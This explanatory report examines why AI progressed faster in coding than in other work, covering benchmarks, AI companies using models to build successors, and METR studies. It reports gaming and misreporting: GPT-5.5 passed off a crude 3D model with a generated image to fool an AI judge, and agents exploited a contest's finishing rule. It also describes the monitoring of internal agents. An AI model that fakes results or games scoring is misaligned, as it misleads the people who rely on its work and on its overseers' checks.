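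Some of the gain on the Remote Labor Index came from bigger budgets and better tools. Agents in the original tests had $30 for each project. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The models ran inside their developers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, with an added ability to use a screen. Agents can apparently do a good deal of design work by writing code, so companies' investment in coding may have helped with freelance projects that seem unrelated to software.

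The Center for AI Safety also tested whether longer freelance projects are harder for AI, and found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as the time professionals had needed increased. Transcribing music or trying out a real-time game is quick for a professional but still beyond current models, while digital art or programming that takes a person hours may take a model minutes. The time a task takes people, which is the best measure for software, therefore cannot show how far AI's progress in freelance work lags behind its progress in software.

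Checking freelance work is hard too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge projects by opening their files and comparing the two versions. It was accurate on the older models used to adjust it, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model with an attractive picture from an image generator. To catch this, the judge had to open the 3D model in the right program, and current agents are poor at that kind of work. Training a model with such a judge would reward it for producing convincing fakes.

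By one comparison, models could do office writing before they could do programming of similar length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports experienced workers' assessments of AI output on more than 6,000 text tasks drawn from US job descriptions. Models succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting around an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and at more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model had a software horizon of only about four minutes.

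The two standards of success differ greatly, though. Mertens and colleagues forecast performance at "minimally sufficient quality" and selected tasks that language models could plausibly attempt, whereas a software repair has to pass its tests. A company can often use a passing repair after a quick review, but someone still has to read and rewrite a barely adequate memo. Programming may therefore lead other skills by less in raw ability than in the amount of work people can hand over to models.

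Paleka predicted that progress outside AI research would be slow and then abrupt. Mertens and colleagues found little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks, since performance improved steadily across many of them. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, rose more than sixfold in under a year. This looks more like a jump, but the scores started so low that most projects are still not completed.

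### Moravec's paradox

People who think difficulty determined the order in which AI gained skills often cite an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes the passage and gives the example of a chess-playing robot, for which choosing a move is now the easy part and picking up the pieces is the hard part.

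The usual explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, while formal reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it. A computer can therefore beat people at reasoning without being especially good at it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. He doubts that evolutionary age fully explains the difference, because communication is an old skill and yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

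In the same Epoch AI essay, Erdil also sets out a more detailed theory and uses it to project which tasks in the economy AI will take over first, though he admits he has less evidence than he would like. He later defends this way of forecasting in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, arguing that the alternative, extrapolating from what current systems can do, has failed before. For example, Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that computers would take over jobs where programmers could plan for every contingency, but later methods that learn from data overturned that forecast.

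In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that nobody has ever tested the paradox, that it can't predict which problems will be hard for AI, and that it really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Selection alone could produce the pattern. If 100 tasks were split evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, the full list would show no such pattern. But if researchers lost interest in the 25 that are easy for both and avoided the 25 that are hard for both, each of the remaining 50 would be easy for one and hard for the other.

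*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* similarly argues that a task's difficulty for people is unrelated to its difficulty for machines, rather than inversely related. If so, knowing that people find programming hard would not have helped anyone predict that AI would learn it early.

Events since Erdil's essay partly support the paradox. He published it in December 2024, before models solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems and while driving was still improving slowly. Somebody who expected research mathematics to come before reliable everyday competence would have been right. But the paradox gives no reason for programming to come before law or accounting, which is the comparison that matters most here, because all three are recent human inventions that require long training. It also doesn't explain the order in which computers mastered board and card games.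 These games are all recent too, but computers mastered chess in 1997, Go in 2016 and poker between 2017 and 2019. METR attributes the delay to the enormous number of possible positions, which has nothing to do with human evolution.

The paradox is therefore better at distinguishing extremes, such as solving equations and doing housework, than at ranking office skills by difficulty. It supports the idea that difficulty partly explains why robots lag behind language models, but it explains very little about why coding is ahead of accounting.

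### How the choice of tests affects the comparison

Comparing progress across skills requires a test for each skill, and people build tests where they expect progress. METR thinks its results may over-represent fields where progress is fast for this reason. It also notes that tests are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easier to train for than the real work they represent. Epoch AI suspects the opposite bias, because tests that the best models fail get more attention.

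Coding tests are the cheapest to build, as Yang and colleagues showed with their software tasks. By contrast, about 90% of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 came from a small group of trained staff, who had to learn each field from tutorials before building the files, websites and scoring. Interviews with professionals produced good ideas but cost too much to use widely, and questionnaires yielded few usable tasks. Tasks proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic files or loopholes in the scoring.

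Even within coding, the choice of test can decide the result. In its Astra announcement OpenAI listed scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and Astra, released in September. All are percentages:

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 | 20.6 |
| Coding | DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0 | 97.6 | 14.6 |
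| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0 (offline, partial credit) | 65.7 | 72.6 | 6.9 |
| Professional work | AutomationBench | 18.1 | 41.4 | 23.3 |
| Professional work | Internal data science tasks | 30.5 | 40.9 | 10.4 |

Coding improved three times as much as computer use when measured by Terminal-Bench, but hardly at all when measured by DeepSWE. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional work, and the gain on AutomationBench fits that, but the gain on Terminal-Bench is nearly as large. Scores are no easier to compare across skills than gains are. GPT-5.4 scored much higher on GDPval than on SWE-bench Pro, but that doesn't mean it is better at accounting than at programming.

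Despite these problems, the tests can still show large gaps between skills. No plausible choice of tests would have put computer use level with coding in 2025, when the time horizon for computer use was at least 40 times shorter. Smaller differences, such as whether coding or mathematics improved faster in a given year, depend too much on the choice of tests to be evidence about causes. METR notes that hardly any of the tests it examined measure the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, so there is little basis for comparing progress in that work with progress in coding.

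## How AI companies use their own models to build the next ones

AI companies use their own models to help build new ones, and since June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published figures on the results. These figures cover actual AI development work, which public tests can only imitate. But each company chooses what to count, and outsiders seldom see the underlying records.

### The steps of the loop

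AI models can start helping to build their successors by debugging training jobs, as Claude did at Anthropic. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of these jobs. According to Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster of linked computers that ran the jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crash, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

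Suppose that Claude had failed. The loop would then continue like this:

1. The engineer sees that the jobs still crash and finds the cause herself. She now knows what the model tried and what it should have tried.
2. Her team saves a copy of the broken setup, the complaint, and a program that checks whether the jobs run. Together these make an evaluation, which the team can give to every later model.
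3. The team turns other failures into training environments. It keeps these separate from the evaluation, because a model that had practised the same problem might pass without having learned anything general.
4. A model writes variations in which other settings are broken, and the checking program discards any that don't crash.
5. The next model trains on these tasks along with everything else. The engineer gets it before customers do and gives it harder problems, some of which it fails.

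Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that Claude runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that Anthropic credits this use of Claude with better "compute multipliers", which are techniques for training and running models with fewer resources.

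Anthropic also tracks how often its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over mid-task, so it records failures. But the uses listed in the prospectus don't include turning those failures into training tasks. It is reasonable to guess that Anthropic does this anyway, since it has discussed spending $1 billion on training environments and could make some from its own work.

AI companies can repeat this cycle quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. If Anthropic's staff got each model when it was ready, they had a stronger assistant every month or two.

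### How much of the code is AI-written

The best-known figures are shares and amounts of code:

| Company and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines accepted into the company's main codebase that its records attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines the typical engineer adds to the codebase per day |
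| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Average daily volume of code contributed per engineer |
| Google, 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generates |

Anthropic's share was in the low single digits before it previewed Claude Code in February 2025. The company calls the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders earlier said 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. The 90% in the prospectus is harder to interpret because, as Infobae points out, Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human revision. The apparent rise from 80% to 90% may therefore come partly from a different way of counting.

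The share of lines written by AI also leaves out the work of deciding what the code should do. If an engineer describes a change in three sentences, rejects two versions and accepts the third, all of the code counts as written by AI. Google's figure has the same limitation.

If an engineer added 100 lines of code a day in 2024, 45 times as many would be 4,500, which would take more than six hours to read at five seconds a line. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change for faults. When it ran this check on past changes, it found that the check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

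Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but no company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes didn't really save four years of work. The amount of code is also growing outside AI companies. GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 rate.

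Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, passed the company's monthly staff costs in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month. The staff costs exclude pay in company shares, and customer prices include a margin that Anthropic doesn't pay itself. The figure is good evidence that managers want the work done, but it measures usage, so an agent that tries the same failed repair a hundred times also raises it.

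### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

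One example is replacing a model's attention mechanism with one that uses less compute. At AL3, a researcher might have Claude write the new component, read it, tell Claude which short training run to start, and then ask for a chart. At AL4, she would ask once for a replacement and a comparison, then check the result. At AL5, Claude would notice that attention was using too much compute, choose a replacement, test it and add it to the company's training code without being asked.

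Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overstated its own role would raise the score. The scale is also coarse. If raters round to the nearest level, and 25 of 100 tasks deserved a 3.4 in February and a 3.6 in August, the share that Claude leads would jump from zero to 25% because of a small improvement. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably real, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

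The meaning of the percentage also depends on what it is a share of. If the index measures the volume of work, Claude could lead a large part of it while people made nearly all the important decisions, because those decisions take up little of a researcher's week.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, while the whole company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Automatic monitors checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system selected about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for more automated checks and passed about 50 of them on to people. Anthropic may therefore describe work as supervised when a person has looked only at the result.

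### Staff estimates and Claude's own verdicts

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff using its most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times in informal Slack polls, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

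METR has criticised this kind of evidence more than once. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing was poor and people find it hard to estimate such effects. METR also called the October polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and an individual gain is different from a gain for the whole company.

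A large speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller speedup for the whole project. Suppose that staff now do half of a project's work 12 times as fast, while the other half, spent waiting for chips or reviewing code, takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54 of the old time, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. A researcher who thinks only of the first half can honestly report a gain of 12 times.

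Anthropic has also measured success directly. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. A session counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. This is stricter than asking staff whether they were pleased, but the judge may miss the same mistakes as the agent, and the score doesn't reflect mistakes that engineers find later.

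To test its models' research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026 when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that had been shown how the session ended then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

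These were moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, the model would win about 42% overall. Still, the improvement from 51% to 64% in five months suggests that the models' judgement about the next step can be measured and is improving. The test is also an example of Anthropic making evaluations from its staff's everyday work, although it used the researchers' mistakes and not Claude's.

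### Whether research has become faster

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves improve. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and using data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It found that scores on AECI, the company's version of Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR's best guess is that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

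METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one.

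Outsiders cannot check that 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given rivals a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is hard to say exactly how much AI is helping.

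METR acknowledges two weaknesses in the measurement, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The first weakness is directly relevant to why programming came early. If the loop mainly speeds up skills that a program can score, faster research would widen the lead of coding and mathematics over office work, as Reed expects.

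The cause is also disputed. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that AI is about to improve itself explosively, argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the increased pace, though they leave open how much came from AI. Their finding makes the 80% less certain, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments.

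Anthropic's own estimates have risen with each new model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, traces them from at least 1.5 times in the September system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. The September estimate did not establish a sustained doubling. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. With public models alone, thezvi concedes that one could argue there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

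### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

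In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. In the amended prospectus of 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though no current model had. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that, according to the same filing, Anthropic had not always noticed past accelerations immediately and did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

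Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the removed evidence, argued four days later that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company amended its prospectus again and said it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

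Anthropic's latest official position is a forecast. It is more credible than most company forecasts because METR's independent estimate is close to the doubling the policy requires, and because admitting to a safety threshold invites scrutiny. But Anthropic announced it to prospective shareholders, some of whom would welcome faster research.

### OpenAI's and Google's records

OpenAI's "research intern" needed help with longer tasks, and the company has since published more detail about how its agents fail. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reports that OpenAI's models completed, without help, 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. From January to July 2026, the length of task they completed unaided 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and the July figure was close to the average for the whole period. Naam therefore sees little sign that unaided research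 improved over those months.

METR's 80% time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, 12 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest. Failures also compound over a chain of tasks. If a project consisted of ten tasks in a row, each with an 86% chance of success, and any failure ruined it, the model would finish 22% of projects (0.86¹⁰). Agents can sometimes notice and repair a failure, so this calculation is too pessimistic for real work, but it shows why people still have to step in.

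OpenAI released an update in November with a longer series and a revised method, and Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable instructions and faulty tools. Naam now argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted, having earlier described its progress as flat.

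OpenAI's time estimates may not be directly comparable with METR's. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam accepts that an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a task they put at 15 minutes could take more than two hours on METR's scale, and most of the gap would disappear.

A constant success rate can also hide progress, because staff choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose that in January researchers give a model 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, all 15 minutes long, and it succeeds at every easy task and no hard one. By July the model can do half of the hard tasks, so the researchers give it 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. It succeeds at 60 + 20 = 80, the same as before, although it has improved. Anthropic warns that changes in workload affect its own success rates in this way.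 A company could avoid this problem by giving each new model the same saved tasks.

Naam's case is strongest against the idea that AI already does research alone, which Anthropic doesn't claim either. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are consistent if good agents make researchers much faster but soon go wrong when left alone. That also fits METR's finding that Anthropic's research advances mainly with AI's assistance. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI, and he is right that outsiders can't use its index to test this explanation, because the index doesn't include success rates by task length. The forecasts address whether such assistance could grow into a self-sustaining loop.

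### Would the loop work for a company of lawyers?

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Arvind Narayanan says that he and a colleague had been writing essays on how lawyers and journalists should adapt to AI, but software engineers and AI researchers faced the question first. One explanation is that AI companies are full of programmers, who are expert users of the models they build. If that were the whole explanation, a company full of lawyers could use and improve its own models for legal work in the same way.

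A large law firm that trained its own model would find it harder to turn failures into evaluations. Lawyers using the model every day would spot a dangerous clause as quickly as a programmer spots a bad repair. But a repaired training job either runs or crashes, while a court may not interpret a clause for ten years, if it ever does. Rewarding the model for matching the contract the senior partner finally approved, as in Wei and colleagues' method, would also teach it the partner's mistakes. If the model invented new contracts to practise on, no program could discard the bad ones.

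*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) partly attributes AI's progress in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting to quick, clear feedback. Expert users provide some of that feedback, but they can't make a court rule sooner.

The failures that expert staff find are also not very expensive to replace. If each of 2,000 researchers sees one instructive failure a day, and one in twenty of those failures becomes a usable training task, that gives 25,000 tasks over 250 working days. At the $200 to $2,000 developers usually pay for a task, they would cost $5 million to $50 million, a small part of the $1 billion Anthropic discussed spending. A company could get similar material by hiring lawyers by the hour, as OpenAI did with former bankers.

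Noticing a failure also doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. Everyone at OpenAI reads English, so some of its staff presumably noticed GPT-5.2's poor prose, but the company released the model anyway. The staff's expertise matters most for skills the company has already decided to improve.

A law firm would not get this compounding, because better legal drafting doesn't help the engineers who train its model. Suppose each round of the loop takes six months at first and makes a model 10% better at its task. The law firm completes four rounds in two years, so its model is 46% better. At the AI company, each round also shortens the next by 10%, so the rounds take 6, 5.4, 4.9, 4.4 and 3.9 months. It completes its fifth round just after two years, and its model is 61% better. The AI company's advantage is modest at first, and it exists only if the length of a round depends on the amount of work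 rather than a shortage of chips.

This gives AI companies a reason besides their staff's expertise to favour AI research, but it doesn't make research judgement easier to train. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics current models are so good at, where great persistence uncovers many easy gains. He may be right about experiments that take an hour on a few chips, since an agent can try hundreds and keep what works. But the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat like that, so both staff and models get very little practice at choosing them.

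## Tests of whether coding skill carries over to research

Outsiders can't observe most of the research inside AI companies, but they can test parts of it. Some have measured how much more work programmers finish when they use AI. Others have given coding agents a research problem and a budget, then compared the agents' results with people's. If coding skill carried over fully to research, the agents should handle open research questions about as well as they handle software.

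### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a controlled trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

In August 2025, METR began a follow-up trial with 57 developers, including ten from the earlier one (METR 2026). With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between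 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI cuts her total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If she keeps two of those four tasks out of the trial, METR would measure a drop from 80 hours to 70, a saving of only 12.5%. An outside reanalysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this concern. It estimates a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

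Researchers can avoid this problem by following the ordinary work of a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. The company's chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

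AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain. Two stricter methods gave gains of less than 20% that could be due to chance, though the researchers think those methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time. The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

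By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, close to the share of contributions that Anthropic credits to Claude. So a company where AI writes 90% of the code may get only 1.5 to 2 times as many changes from each programmer. Those changes also need checking, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company undid did not rise, but that is a crude measure of quality.

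The gain also varied by project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The newer projects use more modern tools, so the difference may not be due to age.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that AI tools increased the amount of code they wrote more than the amount of software they released. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%, interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the 180% gain in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

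They explain this by weak links, meaning the steps that people still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows how much this limits the gain. Let C be the amount of coding and H the human effort on everything else, both starting at 1, and assume that they matter equally:

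output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If C rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26%. AI research would face a similar limit if agents could do all the programming but people still had to supply the judgement at the old pace.

### Speeding up a small training run

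Making a training program faster is probably the part of AI research closest to ordinary programming. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. These training runs are tiny compared with frontier ones, but the contest has produced ideas that developers now use widely, such as Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights.

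METR used this contest to illustrate a measure it calls the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human labour produce the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are above it.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors said that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken them about 140 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record and corrected for its tendency to guess too low. From both sources, METR estimated about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

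METR then ran six AI models, starting from a record set in March 2026, and gave each up to $10,000 and 32 chips over five days. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have made training about 4% faster.

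An agent that beats people on a budget of $2,000 may not be able to do it again with another $2,000. According to METR, this is because agents find only certain kinds of improvement and soon use up the ones within reach. They mostly tried small adjustments to existing settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, mostly combinations of a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he admired GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code. He judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 50 to 60% of the time saved. Other changes exploited the exact rule for finishing, for example by stopping training the first time a test reached the target.

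The human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips over all their records, and most of their hours went into ideas that failed. One said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For the agents, by contrast, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost. METR's language-model judge estimated that an original idea takes people about eight times as much effort per 1% improvement as one borrowed from existing work.

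The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the cost of human labour, which is uncertain. If people could make training 1% faster for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be only $120. If it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400, more than METR spent on the agent. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, because it left out the research behind borrowed ideas and the time contributors spent thinking and talking. But OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are on new problems. METR also didn't test people and agents working together, which could be more productive than either working alone.

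### Karpathy's two experiences with agents

In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, a compact program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot from start to finish. Willison recorded at the time that Karpathy had found coding agents "net unhelpful" for it. The agents had learned the usual ways of writing such programs and kept misreading his code because he had done things differently. For example, Karpathy had written his own short routine to combine the results from eight chips after each training step, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one.

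Even then, agents helped with some of the work. Karpathy did not know Rust well, but he used them to write a Rust version of the program that splits text into tokens. He already had a Python version that he understood, and tests to check whether the new one behaved the same way.

By February 2026 he had changed his mind about agents in general. In a post that Willison quotes, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that the newer models could keep working through long tasks. In March he presented autoresearch, a system in which an agent runs hundreds of small experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. In each one, the agent changes the training code, runs it briefly and checks the score.

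Others soon copied the method. Tobias Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, used a version of it on Liquid, a 20-year-old program that turns templates into web pages. After about 120 automatic experiments, the agent's changes made Liquid 53% faster on the company's speed test. Willison thinks this would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 existing tests, which showed whether a faster version still worked.

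Agents that had been no help with nanochat in October were running experiments on it by March. The models had clearly improved, but the job had also changed. In October, Karpathy wanted code that fitted his own unusual design. In autoresearch, a change counts as an improvement if the score gets better, even if he would have written it differently. He still chose the program, the goal and the metric, so his two experiences are little evidence of whether agents had become better at choosing what to work on.

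### Research problems with a score

A team with members at Anthropic gave agents the harder problem of devising ways to change a model's behaviour (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The team chose ten known faults of AI models, including sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

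For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained a small model on one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

The score measured what fraction of the possible improvement a method had achieved on each of three to five tests. If a model scored 40% before training and 70% afterwards, it had closed half the gap to a perfect score, so the method got 0.5. The program then combined the test results using a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that got 0.5 on one test and 0.02 on another would have an ordinary average of 0.26 but a geometric mean of √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics,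 general knowledge or following instructions.

The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team then asked 28 researchers with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each devising a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

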